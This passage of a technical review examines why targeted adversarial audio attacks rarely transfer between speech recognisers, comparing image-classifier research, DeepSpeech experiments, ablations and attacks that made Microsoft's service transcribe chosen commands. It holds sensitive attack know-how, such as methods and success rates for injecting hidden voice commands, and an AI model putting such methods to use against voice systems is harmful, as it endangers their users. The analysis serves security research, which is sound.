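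In a related test, they made untargeted examples on VGG-16 with a single gradient step. When two networks both misclassified an image, the networks gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases. In the plane around the photograph, each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so an attack confined to that plane couldn't produce any of the others, however large the perturbation.

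In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found that the boundaries of different kinds of model are close together in many directions, including the direction from one ordinary image to another. They also found many mutually perpendicular directions that led to errors. Cox and Bunzel report that the space spanned by these directions has about 25 dimensions, and note that two models' spaces are more likely to overlap when they have more dimensions. Shared boundaries explain why errors transfer, but don't guarantee that the models will make the same error.

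The same reasoning applies to speech. Two recognisers may both fail on a perturbed word because both have learned the range of pronunciations that count as that word. One might then output "hat" and the other "cap", so the attack has caused an error in both but has succeeded in only one if the attacker wanted "hat".

### Smoothness and other factors from image research

The first-order formula holds only near the original input. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, measured how quickly gradients change by altering each pixel value in an image by at most 1 out of 255 and comparing the gradients before and after. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for two versions that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples.

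The more stable model was a much better surrogate. With a limit of 16 out of 255 per pixel value, untargeted examples made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled four other networks 76% of the time on average, compared with 44% for the ordinary version. (Both figures include images that the target models would have misclassified anyway.) But more adversarial training didn't always help. Jiang and Chen compared ResNet-50s trained against perturbations of different sizes and tested the resulting attacks on Swin-B, a type of vision transformer:

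| Perturbation limit in the surrogate's training (out of 255) | Share of images that Swin-B misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 88.4% |
| 1 | 86.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% |
| 4 | 62.2% |
| 8 | 44.4% |

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) explains this pattern as a trade-off. It derives a lower bound on transfer that depends on the models' smoothness and the similarity of their gradients. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, but strong adversarial training also makes its gradients less like those of an ordinary model. In *The Scissors Effect*, randomly resizing and padding the image during the attack raised average transfer from the ordinary ResNet-50 by 14.6 percentage points, while a measure of how well the signs of the two models' gradients agreed at the original image rose by only 0.005. Average gradient alignment at the original image is therefore a poor predictor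 of the exact transfer rate.

*TRS* (2021) derives upper and lower bounds on transfer, including an upper bound for targeted attacks. The upper bound falls when the two models have less similar gradients, smaller gradients or smoother losses. This is compatible with the finding that smooth surrogates help attackers. When both models are smooth, their losses curve too little to make up for gradients that point in different directions. Smoothness in the surrogate alone makes the attack less likely to get caught in irregularities in the surrogate's loss.

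Other image studies examine which parts of a perturbation transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made on adversarially trained surrogates transferred across varied families of networks, and suggests that they change features many models use. Perturbations from ordinary surrogates also transferred well to closely related designs, such as from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) cites evidence that the part of an image gradient specific to one model lies mostly in fine detail (high spatial frequencies).

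In 2022 Abdullah and colleagues compiled eleven factors that earlier research, mostly on image classifiers, had linked to transfer. Five concern the models: the smoothness of their gradients, their complexity, accuracy and architecture, and how often their outputs agree. Four concern the attack: its algorithm, the number of steps, the frequencies in the perturbation and the surrogate's confidence in the wrong output. The other two are the number of possible labels and the asymmetry of transfer between two models.

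Confidence is particularly relevant to speech because many audio attacks try to keep the perturbation quiet and stop soon after the surrogate model outputs the chosen text. The adversarial example therefore lies just past the surrogate's boundary, and a small difference in the target model's boundary is enough to make the attack fail. Theory predicts that louder, higher-confidence examples will transfer better, but not necessarily often.

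The first-order formula is not specific to images. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approximation to speech recognisers fine-tuned from a public model. The attacker uses the public model's gradient to create perturbations, so the researchers trained the fine-tuned copies to respond less to these perturbations. Attacks then transferred much less.

### Arguments from the structure of speech recognisers

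In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues describe several ways in which speech recognisers differ from image classifiers. Most of their arguments concern the difficulty of making an adversarial example, not of transferring it to another system. Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2018 that an attacker with white-box access could overcome these difficulties, at least on DeepSpeech, where their attack always succeeded.

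**Fixed feature extraction.** The survey presents the fixed MFCC step, which has no equivalent in most image classifiers, mainly as a weakness that signal-processing attacks can exploit. In principle, it should also help optimisation attacks transfer between two recognisers that share it. The step turns one second of audio into 1,274 numbers, with 13 basic values in each of 98 frames, and the rates of change add no independent information. The audio affects either model only through these numbers, so both gradients lie in the same space of at most 1,274 dimensions, instead of the 16,000 dimensions of the raw audio. Even unrelated gradients in that space would have a typical cosine of at least 0.028, compared with 0.008 for the raw audio.

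However, when Abdullah and colleagues removed the MFCC step from a small recogniser in 2022, targeted attacks transferred more often. They attribute the increase to losing the step's regularising effect, which makes models less sensitive to perturbations. In the first-order formula, a smaller ‖g_t‖ could outweigh better alignment. The shared-features argument may be more useful for recognisers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, which share many learned features.

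**Memory across time.** To attack a recurrent network, an attacker has to compute gradients back through every earlier frame. According to the survey, these gradients can become extremely large or small, which makes the optimisation harder. Memory could also hinder transfer, because small differences between models can build up. If one model's internal state grew by 2% more than another's at every frame, it would be about 2.7 times as large after 50 frames, or one second in DeepSpeech. In the 2022 experiments, replacing the recurrent layer also made attacks transfer more often, which supports the idea that recurrence matters. But Whisper's encoder and wav2vec 2.0 use Transformers instead of recurrent networks, so recurrence can't explain a failure to transfer between them.

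The survey argues that a chosen transcript can be difficult to produce because text consists of separate letters or words. But a CTC model outputs continuous probabilities, so an attacker can gradually raise the probability of the chosen text. Image labels are discrete too. The important difference is that an image classifier chooses one label, while a speech recogniser chooses a series of letters or words.

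Beam search decoding has no usable gradient, which makes an attack harder to construct, but an attacker can work with the probabilities that enter the search and then check the final transcript. Decoding can hinder transfer if the two systems use different search settings, vocabularies or language models. If they use the same decoder, any difference in their outputs must start before decoding, although the decoder may turn a small difference in probabilities into a different word.

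### How sentence length affects transfer

If each of n chosen words transfers independently with probability p, the whole sentence transfers with probability

pⁿ

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gets at least one word wrong. If it gets each word wrong with probability q, again independently, the attack succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

These probabilities are separate because a wrong word is usually not the one the attacker chose. The table shows what happens when 90% of the chosen words transfer in a targeted attack, and when an untargeted attack makes 10% of words wrong.

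| Words in the sentence | Whole chosen sentence transfers (p = 0.9) | At least one word is wrong (q = 0.1) | Expected share of words wrong (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 10% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% | 10% |

Longer sentences therefore make targeted attacks less likely to transfer and untargeted attacks more likely to. For half of all targeted attacks with 15-word sentences to transfer, each word would have to transfer about 95.5% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the best targeted method produced a single chosen image label slightly less often than that, even on the easiest undefended model.

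The advantage for untargeted attacks depends on how success is measured. If any error counts, an attack looks much more successful on long sentences, but the recogniser is also more likely to make a mistake in them without an attack. At an error rate of 5% per word, it makes at least one mistake in 54% of unattacked 15-word sentences. The WER avoids this problem because the expected share of wrong words stays at the per-word error rate q, whatever the sentence length. Length therefore can't explain the untargeted score of about 91% that Olivier and colleagues measured in 2022, so most individual words must have been wrong.

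The calculation also assumes that words transfer independently, which is unlikely. Nafez and colleagues describe a speech recogniser's predictions as correlated, and some recordings are probably easier to attack than others. Suppose every word transfers in half of the recordings, and each word transfers independently with probability 0.8 in the other half. The average probability per word is still 0.9, but a 15-word sentence now transfers 52% of the time instead of 21%. At the extreme, if either all the words in a recording transfer or none do, the sentence transfers 90% of the time, whatever its length. Correlation can also make a sentence less likely to transfer, for example if almost every recording contains one or two words that fail.

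Counting frames instead of words makes transfer look even harder, but the chance that every frame matches is only a lower limit on the chance that the text does. Abdullah and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the target model has to give each frame the attacker's chosen character, so that a few mistakes could turn "cat" into "hat". If each of 150 frames had to be right and each was right 99% of the time, all of them would be right only 22% of the time. But CTC accepts many alignments of the same text. In "ccaatt", changing the second frame to a blank still gives "cat", while changing it to "h" gives "chat".

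Language models also make transfer harder to predict, because they can help or hurt the attacker. A decoder that favours common phrases may correct "open the frunt door" to "open the front door", completing the attacker's command. It may also replace an unusual name with a common word, or choose a fluent sentence that matches neither the attacker's command nor the speaker's words. The language modelling built into Whisper's decoder can have either effect.

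Short commands can test how much length matters. If each word transferred independently half of the time, a three-word command would transfer once in eight attempts. If each word transferred a tenth of the time, the command would still transfer once in a thousand attempts. So if three-word commands never transfer in many thousands of attempts, the individual words must hardly ever transfer either, and length can't be the main obstacle.

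## Speech recognisers trained identically

In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues tested whether short adversarial commands transfer between nearly identical speech recognisers, as part of a survey they published at a security conference in 2021. The surrogate and target models had the same design, training data and settings. These are close to the best conditions an attacker who relies on transfer could have, yet none of the commands transferred.

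### The DeepSpeech experiments

Abdullah and colleagues trained nine DeepSpeech models on LibriSpeech, a public collection of English audiobook recordings, and changed only the random seed. Training passed through the data 13 times and brought the models to a WER of about 8%. They also trained models with the same seed, to represent an attacker who knows everything about how the target model was made. (The text of the paper mentions nine of these models, but the captions mention only one.)

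They then chose 98 test recordings that all the models transcribed correctly. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, they altered these recordings so that a surrogate model would output one of 11 sentences of three to eight words, such as "open the door", "take a picture" and "transfer money to my account". Each attack ran for 1,000 steps, and the researchers saved successful versions along the way. Some were quiet and only just fooled the surrogate, while others were louder and led it to give the chosen sentence a confidence above 0.9.

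This produced 17,243 adversarial examples. No other model transcribed any of them as the chosen sentence, even if it had the same seed as the surrogate. The chosen sentence wasn't among the other models' ten most likely transcriptions either, so a slightly different decoder would be unlikely to make the attacks succeed.

Abdullah and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, in case the failure was specific to Carlini and Wagner's attack. It trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit, here 5%, and can continue well past the point where the surrogate outputs the chosen text. Every example they kept had a confidence above 0.9, and again none transferred.

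The number of examples in this second test is uncertain. The July 2020 version of the paper prints a total of 239,968, but the rows of its table add up to 304,261 because the printed total omits the 64,293 examples for "open the door". The text gives 250,000 for eight sentences, while the table lists nine. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, since none of the examples succeeded.

These large totals make the evidence look stronger than it is, because many examples are successive versions of the same attack. The first test used 98 recordings and 11 sentences, which give at most 1,078 different combinations, with about 16 examples of each. If each combination independently had a 0.3% chance of transferring, the chance that none of the 1,078 would transfer is only about 4%. The true rate for this attack is therefore probably below 0.3%, which is still very low.

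The three-word commands show that sentence length isn't the main obstacle. The three such commands and 98 recordings give at most 294 combinations. If each word had transferred independently 22% of the time, a three-word command would have transferred 1.1% of the time, and the chance of all 294 failing would have been only 4%. Individual words therefore probably transferred less than 22% of the time, well below the best rates for single image labels.

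Abdullah and colleagues counted only exact matches with the chosen sentence. They didn't report how many words the other models got wrong, so the same files may have worked quite well as untargeted attacks. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) still cites the finding that targeted optimisation attacks are unlikely to transfer between real speech recognisers, but its own untargeted attack raised WER from 2% to as much as 19% on a CTC model it was not made for.

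### Aiming at a nearby transcription

Abdullah and colleagues next tested whether an attack aimed at a chosen text could transfer at all, and made the task as easy as they could. Instead of a command, they targeted the transcription that the surrogate ranked second or third most likely for the unaltered recording. In their example, the recording says "Mary had a little lamb" and the second most likely transcription might be "Mary belittled a lamb". Every model had transcribed the unaltered recordings correctly, so any success must come from the perturbation.

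| Text the attacker chose | Transfer, low-confidence examples | Transfer, high-confidence examples | Chosen text among the target model's ten likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second most likely transcription | 6.5% | 40% | 68% |
| Third most likely transcription | 3.0% | 31% | 63% |
| One of the 11 commands | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is harder to interpret than the others because Abdullah and colleagues give no figure for unaltered audio. The models learned from the same recordings, so the surrogate's second choice may often be among another model's ten most likely transcriptions even before an attack.

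Confidence made a large difference to transfer, as theory predicts. Abdullah and colleagues also explain this by distance from the surrogate's decision boundary, since low-confidence examples lie just past it and high-confidence ones lie further beyond.

Only 6.5% of low-confidence examples transferred, which suggests that the target model's boundary is nearly always further away than the surrogate's in the direction of the perturbation. If the two boundaries differed only by chance, the target's would be nearer about half the time, and about half of even the low-confidence examples would transfer. An optimisation attack would be expected to produce this difference, because it searches for a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, and other models' outputs may not change as quickly in that direction.

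A simplified calculation shows why confidence helps with nearby texts but not with commands. Suppose only two words compete for one place in the transcript, the correct one and the attacker's. Let g be the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the correct word is in the unaltered audio, and assume that g is the same for both models. The attack moves the surrogate past the boundary until the attacker's word leads by m on the same scale, a total change of g + m. If a fraction k of this change carries over to the target model, the attacker's word wins there only if k(g + m) is greater than g, or

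k > g / (g + m)

If the correct word starts out ten times as probable as the attacker's word, g is 2.3. An attack that gives the attacker's word a probability of 0.51 has an m of 0.04, so 98% of the change must carry over. At a probability of 0.9, m is 2.2 and 51% is enough. But if the correct word starts out a million times as probable, as it might when the two words sound nothing alike, g is 13.8 and 86% must carry over even at a probability of 0.9. An attack that aims for a command has to meet a condition like this at nearly every word, whereas a transcription close to the correct one may differ from it at only one or two.

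Distance from the decision boundary also affects whether image attacks transfer, but the results are more favourable to the attacker. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues found that an input is, on average, further from a model's decision boundary than two models' boundaries are from each other in the same direction. An image attack that goes somewhat past the first boundary will therefore often cross the second. In the speech experiment, going further past the boundary helped, but more than half of the high-confidence examples still failed on the easiest possible text.

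### Randomness in GPU training

Abdullah and colleagues attribute the failures to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which they trained the models. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order affects the last digits. If a computer keeps only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences can grow until two runs with the same seed produce noticeably different models. Abdullah and colleagues think an attacker would have to predict this randomness as well as know the design, data, settings and seed.

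GPU randomness can produce different models. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) reports training copies of a classifier to imitate it. When the copies had the same starting weights and order of training data as the original, so that only GPU randomness remained, they agreed with it on at most 93.7% of test inputs. With none of the randomness controlled, they agreed on 93.4%. Using the same seed therefore raised agreement by at most 0.3 percentage points, which fits the finding that same-seed speech recognisers were no easier to attack than the others.

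But this doesn't explain why the attacks failed on either group. Researchers train image classifiers on GPUs too, and attacks transfer even between classifiers that differ much more. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this transfer to patterns in the data that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can easily change. Different classifiers tend to learn the same patterns, even with different random seeds, because the patterns are in the data.

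To test this idea, the researchers altered images so that a ResNet-50 would give them chosen wrong labels, then trained five kinds of network on the altered images with those labels. The kinds that learned most from this training set, measured by accuracy on ordinary test images, were also the kinds to which ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often. No similar result is known for DeepSpeech. If two DeepSpeech models rely on the same fragile patterns in sound, Abdullah and colleagues' attacks did not exploit them in a way that made whole commands transfer.

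Results from models that differ only in their seed are more directly comparable. Gupta and colleagues' targeted image attacks worked almost as well on classifiers with a different seed as on the classifiers they were made on. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that examples made on a single model with a different seed still fooled the target model, though less often than examples made on the target itself. Examples made on several models with different seeds together came close to the success of a direct attack. The random differences between these models didn't prevent transfer, but the comparison with attacks that make a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence is loose, because a malware detector has far fewer possible outputs.

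The near-neighbour test also contradicts the strongest version of the GPU argument, because up to 40% of the examples transferred even though Abdullah and colleagues did not try to predict the randomness. In any case, an attacker who could reproduce every random detail of training would have an exact copy of the target model, so the attack would no longer depend on transfer.

GPU randomness is better understood as a source of small differences between models. Another cause must make these differences matter more in speech recognition than in image classification. Abdullah and colleagues come close to saying this when, after the second attack fails, they attribute the difficulty to some inherent property of speech recognisers. In 2022, Abdullah and colleagues looked for that property by testing six factors, including the MFCC step, recurrence and vocabulary size.

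### The argument that the attacks were overfitted

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, reject the idea of an inherent obstacle to transfer. They suggest that Abdullah and colleagues' perturbations were overfitted, meaning that they relied on details of one DeepSpeech model and contained only weak traces of the chosen sentence. On this view, transfer depends mainly on how robust the perturbation is, and less on how similar the models are.

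Chen and colleagues began with the same Carlini and Wagner attack, using DeepSpeech 0.1.0 as the surrogate. They added a method that other researchers had developed for playing adversarial audio through loudspeakers. It makes the perturbation work despite simulated noise and filtering. A perturbation that depends on very precise sample values tends to fail under these conditions, so the optimisation has to produce a more robust one. Randomly resizing an image during an attack serves much the same purpose.

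They chose ten everyday commands and started from two-second clips of songs. For each command they saved 150 versions of the audio as the attack progressed, kept those that worked on the surrogate, and tried them on two later versions of DeepSpeech and on Microsoft's commercial speech service, which they reached both through its programming interface (API) and through its website. Five of the ten commands transferred to at least one of these systems:

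| Command | Worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | DeepSpeech 0.3.0 | Microsoft API | Microsoft website | SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 141 | 140 | 140 | 120 | 90 | 4.9–12.2 |
| How is the weather | 78 | 13 | 12 | 75 | 71 | 5.1–6.2 |
| Open the front door | 59 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 5.3–8.5 |
| Open the website | 69 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 3 | 3.9–7.3 |
| Turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 69 | 4.9–9.3 |

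Across the five commands, 37% of the examples transferred to each of the later DeepSpeech versions and 74% to the Microsoft API. The other five commands produced only fragments, such as "bluetooth" for "connect bluetooth" and "one one" for "call nine one one". Length doesn't explain which commands failed, since "connect bluetooth" was the shortest of the ten.

Chen and colleagues also used a surrogate built with Kaldi, a toolkit for older hybrid recognisers. They used code from an earlier attack called Devil's Whisper to make examples of two commands, "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house", that worked on both Google's and Microsoft's services, but they don't give success rates. Abdullah and colleagues had already acknowledged one exception, a Kaldi-based attack called CommanderSong that transferred to the Chinese company iFlytek's recogniser, but they suspected that iFlytek had fine-tuned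 the same pretrained model. That explanation is less convincing for transfer from DeepSpeech to Microsoft, because nothing suggests that the two share weights.

The experiments therefore show that a chosen command can transfer between separately developed recognisers, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The 141 examples of "where is my car" are versions of one attack on one song clip, so they aren't 141 independent trials. The evidence consists of ten commands, five of which succeeded. Chen and colleagues also counted a transfer as successful if the command appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcriptions or the Microsoft API's top five, whereas a voice assistant would normally act only on the first. This lenient rule can't explain the whole disagreement, because Abdullah and colleagues also checked the ten most likely transcriptions and found none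 of their commands.

The original audio probably matters more. Abdullah and colleagues started from clear speech, so their perturbations had to stop the target model from transcribing one sentence and make it transcribe another. A song clip may contain singing, but no clearly spoken sentence that the recogniser would transcribe confidently.

Chen and colleagues' perturbations were also loud. At SNRs of about 4 to 12 dB, the song's amplitude is only 1.6 to 4 times the perturbation's, compared with 32 times at 30 dB. But Abdullah and colleagues' second attack may have been about as loud. They don't say what their 5% limit refers to. If it means 5% of the maximum amplitude, and the speech is typically at 10% of that maximum, the SNR could be as low as 6 dB. So loudness alone may not be enough to make a command transfer.

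Another possibility is that the successful perturbations had begun to resemble real speech. CTC accepts a word whether its labels take up many frames or few, so an attack can succeed on the surrogate with a pattern that no person could produce. Chen and colleagues describe a recogniser that accepted "weather" from a sound of about 120 milliseconds, too short for anyone to say the word. When they compared clips of different lengths, the letter timing in one- and two-second clips was closer to that of synthetic speech than in four-second clips, and two-second clips gave the best results. They suggest that timing affects transfer but leave the question for later research.

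This would explain their oddest result, which is that "Turn off the light" transferred to the Microsoft API in 87 of 92 cases but never to the later versions of DeepSpeech, the systems most closely related to the surrogate. A perturbation that worked mainly by imitating the surrogate's peculiarities would be more likely to transfer to DeepSpeech than to Microsoft. If the perturbation instead contained something like a faint, distorted voice, a recogniser that copes better with speech over music would be more likely to pick up the command. A person might then hear it too, and the audio would no longer be an adversarial example in the usual sense. Chen and colleagues released their recordings but report no listening test for these examples.

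Overfitting is a better explanation than GPU randomness because it can account for both the commands that failed and the exceptions. It also explains why a confidence above 0.9 didn't help Abdullah and colleagues' commands, since confidence measures only how well an attack works on the surrogate. But Chen and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. Besides making the perturbation more robust, they changed the original audio, the commands and the target models, and they report no test of the ordinary attack on the same song clips. A decisive test would run both versions of the attack on the same speech recordings, at the same SNR, and test the results on the same set of identically trained models.

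## Removing one component of a speech recogniser at a time

If one part of a speech recogniser keeps chosen sentences from transferring, removing it should let more of them transfer. In 2022 Abdullah and colleagues tested this with an ablation study, which changes one component of a system, retrains the system and measures the difference. The form of the output mattered most. But the recognisers in the study were tiny, and similar changes to full-size ones had no effect.

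### A recogniser for nine words

Abdullah and colleagues began with DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% whatever they removed or changed, so they built a recogniser simple enough for some attacks to transfer. It had about 250,000 trainable weights and recognised only the spoken digits "one" to "nine". The recordings came from Google Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second clips of single words.

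The design otherwise followed the pipeline that attack researchers usually study, with an MFCC step, convolutional layers, a recurrent network and an output of one character per frame. Abdullah and colleagues trained five copies with the same data, settings and random seed, so the copies could differ only because of randomness in GPU training.

The attack was a simplified version of the usual optimisation attack. It penalised loud perturbations but set no upper limit on them, and the paper reports no SNR. For each spoken digit, the attack tried to make the recogniser output each of the other eight. It ran for 500 steps, and the researchers saved a version every 50 steps. Every saved version had a confidence above 0.99 on the surrogate model. The researchers tried each of the resulting 4,050 adversarial examples on the other four copies, counted a success only if the copy output the chosen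 word, and averaged the results over all pairs of models.

As in the 2020 experiments, many of the examples are versions of the same attack. With ten versions of each attack and five surrogate models, there are about 81 separate attacks per model, or roughly one for each pair of different digits. The total is about 400 attacks, so a measured rate of 42% has a margin of error of at least 5 percentage points. Most of the differences in the table are much larger.

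| Change to the recogniser | Targeted transfer | Accuracy | Agreement between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 42% | 95% | 92% |
| Images of digits in place of audio | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Learned layers in place of the MFCC step | 60% | 95% | 94% |
| Convolution in place of the recurrent network | 88% | 94% | 91% |
| One label in place of a character sequence | 99% | Not given | Not given |
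| 30 words in place of 9 | 19% | 92% | 87% |
| Four-word sequences in place of single words | 4% | 95% | 86% |

Agreement is the share of ordinary inputs for which the copies gave the same output. It fell in the two harder tasks at the bottom of the table, so some of the drop in transfer there may be because the models were less alike. Abdullah and colleagues argue that a five-point fall in agreement can't explain a 23-point fall in transfer. The rest of the table supports their argument, since the recognisers without a recurrent network agreed slightly less often than the control models but had twice the transfer rate.

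### Characters, recurrence and MFCC

Replacing the sequence of characters with a single label for the whole clip raised transfer the most, from 42% to 99%, although the audio and the nine words stayed the same.

Spelling may account for much of this. A recogniser that outputs characters can come near the attacker's word and still fail, for example by producing "fine" instead of "five", while a recogniser that must choose one of nine labels can't make that mistake. The nine digit words average four letters, and if each letter transferred independently 80% of the time, a four-letter word would transfer about 41% of the time, close to the control rate. The two kinds of model may therefore respond similarly to the perturbation, with the forced choice of one label turning many near misses into successes. Restricting the control recogniser's output to the nine valid words would have tested this,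 but the study didn't do so.

Replacing the recurrent network with a convolutional layer of about the same size raised transfer to 88%. This would be expected if small differences between two models build up in a recurrent network's memory, since a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring frames and so keeps them local. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) describes a related problem in recurrent networks that read printed text. Their internal features depend on the surrounding characters, so a perturbation that works in one context may fail in another.

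The control recogniser used the simplest kind of recurrent network. Many full-size recognisers have used LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which have extra weights that determine what the network keeps from earlier frames. Abdullah and colleagues expect LSTMs to reduce transfer further because they are more complex, but didn't test them.

Replacing the MFCC step with learned layers had a smaller effect, raising transfer to 60% even though these layers added weights to the model. Without the MFCC step, transfer also fell as the attack ran longer, from 65% after 50 iterations to 57% after 500. With the step, the rate hardly changed. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the longer attacks overfitted the surrogate model and that the MFCC step smooths the features enough to prevent this.

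Chen and colleagues also proposed overfitting as the explanation for the failures on DeepSpeech. The results from the small recognisers only partly support this. Attacks on the control recogniser showed no signs of overfitting, yet they transferred less often than the attacks that did, so something other than long optimisation was limiting transfer in the control.

MFCC features don't hinder transfer in every audio task. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection* (2022) tested systems that decide whether a voice is real or computer-generated. Attacks computed through MFCC features transferred especially well to detectors that also use a two-dimensional table of features over time. Changing the feature extraction settings lowered average transfer by only 1.2%. These detectors have only two possible answers, so the result fits the view that the form of the output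 matters more than the features.

### Vocabulary and sentence length

Raising the vocabulary from 9 to 30 words cut transfer from 42% to 19%. Besides having more possible outputs, a 30-word recogniser probably has to make finer distinctions between sounds, and two copies can learn to make them in different ways. The number of outputs can't fully explain the drop, because recent targeted attacks on image classifiers with 1,000 labels often transfer much more easily.

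The four-word sequences test the rule that a sentence of n independent words transfers with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.42 and n = 4 the rule predicts 3.1%, and the measured rate was 4%. If all four words had always succeeded or failed together, the rate would have stayed at 42%. (The paper describes this as the effect of adding "just a single word", but the sequences were three words longer than the control recordings.)

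The match is less exact than it looks. If this condition included as many separate attacks as the control, the measured 4% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 6%. The prediction also uses the 42% from models trained on single words, while the sequences had their own models. Abdullah and colleagues made each sequence by joining four separate recordings. The words in a natural sentence share a voice, a microphone and a level of background noise, so they are more likely to transfer or fail together.

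If each word transferred independently 42% of the time, a 15-word sentence would transfer about once in 450,000 attempts, but a three-word command would transfer 7% of the time. At that rate, about 22 of the 294 combinations of three-word command and recording on DeepSpeech would have succeeded, but none did.

Length and vocabulary together come much closer to explaining the poor transfer. If each word transfers 19% of the time, the rate for a 30-word vocabulary, a three-word command would transfer 0.7% of the time. That would give about two expected successes in 294 combinations, with a 13% chance of none. DeepSpeech can spell any English word, so its rate per word could easily be lower.

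### Images with a speech recogniser's output

Abdullah and colleagues also trained the same recogniser on images of handwritten digits, to test whether audio itself makes transfer difficult. The transfer rate fell to 19%. An attack that pushed the target model to a random wrong digit would produce the chosen one about 12% of the time, so little of the targeting transferred. On this evidence, changing from audio to images doesn't make attacks transfer.

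Abdullah and colleagues suggest, however, that the way the images were turned into signals may itself have affected how well attacks transferred. Each image had 128 by 128 pixels, and the researchers laid the rows end to end to make a signal of 16,384 values, about as long as one second of audio. Vertically adjacent pixels ended up 128 positions apart. If the MFCC step treats the values as sound sampled 16,000 times a second, any pattern that repeats from row to row becomes a sound that repeats 125 times a second, and a 20-millisecond frame covers two and a half rows. The models still learned to recognise 93% of the digits, but from features designed for speech.

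For comparison, they trained ordinary convolutional image classifiers of about the same size on MNIST, with a single label as output. Targeted transfer was 100%, although these models agreed on only 89% of ordinary images. Transfer on handwritten digits can therefore be very low or complete, depending on the system that processes them. But the two experiments also differed in image size, dataset and attack, so the gap between 19% and 100% doesn't measure the effect of the pipeline alone.

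The 100% rate is surprisingly high, given that Papernot and colleagues measured untargeted transfer rates as low as 49% on the same kind of images with perturbations at least three times as large. They trained their networks on different images, which would lower transfer. A tight limit on the perturbation may also raise the transfer rate, because attacks then succeed only on the easiest images, and those attacks may transfer best. Abdullah and colleagues don't state how many attacks succeeded on the surrogate model.

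Text recognition combines image input and sequence output more naturally. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, attacked a network that reads lines of Chinese text and, like many speech recognisers, is trained with CTC. In each of 158 sentences, they tried to make the network misread one character as a similar-looking one with a different meaning, so that "drive on the left" became "drive on the right". They then gave the altered images to Tesseract, a separate open-source text reader.

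| Part of the image that the attack could change | Chosen text on the surrogate model | Chosen text on Tesseract | Any error on Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 92.4% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| A watermark in the centre | 60.8% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| The edges of the characters | 87.3% | 19.6% | 83.5% |

As in speech recognition, the attack caused many errors but rarely produced the chosen output, even though the attacker needed to change only one character. Tesseract also differs from the surrogate in design and training, which would reduce transfer between image classifiers too. Some of the errors may not come from the optimisation, since an ordinary watermark made Tesseract misread 17.1% of the lines. Even so, an attack on images can also struggle to produce a chosen output when that output is a line of text.

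### Other tests of the output explanation

Olivier and colleagues studied the question in 2022 by making an image attack more demanding and a speech attack less demanding. Their image test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels. The attack had to put k labels at the top of the classifier's ranking in a chosen order, rather than control only the top label. For k = 3, it might have to make the classifier rank a picture of an aeroplane as "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third.

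With one chosen label, attacks made on a ResNet-18 succeeded on a ResNet-50 more than 30% of the time. As the number of chosen labels, k, increased, the rate fell close to 10%, about the rate of random guessing, while success on the surrogate stayed above 95%. Because the score is the share of positions with the correct label, not the share of completely correct rankings, the decline means that the average position became harder to transfer, which multiplying probabilities across positions can't explain. A ranking is an imperfect stand-in for a sentence, though. Labels low in the ranking have small probabilities that two models can easily put in a different order, whereas each word in a transcript only has to be more probable than the alternatives for its own position.

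For the speech test, Olivier and colleagues trained five small Conformers, which combine convolution with the attention mechanism of a Transformer and have no recurrent network. The models had the same design and the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech training data, but different random seeds. The attack only had to make a model add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript, at an SNR of 30 dB. It transferred 18% of the time on average, ranging from 11% to 28% across the 20 pairs of models.

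This is well above 0% and agrees well with the other estimates for single words. The small recogniser with 30 words had a rate of 19%, and the failure of every three-word command on DeepSpeech implied a rate below about 22%. At 18% per word, a five-word sentence would transfer about once in 5,000 attempts. The true rate for most sentences is probably lower, because "But" is easy to add. It is short, it often begins an English sentence, and the attack doesn't have to suppress another word to make room for it.

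*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) reports a comparison that comes close to an ablation on full-size models. Olivier and Raj took an encoder-decoder recogniser built from LSTM networks and made a second recogniser by using only its encoder and decoding with CTC. The two therefore had the same features and encoder weights, and differed only in how they produced text from the encoder's output.

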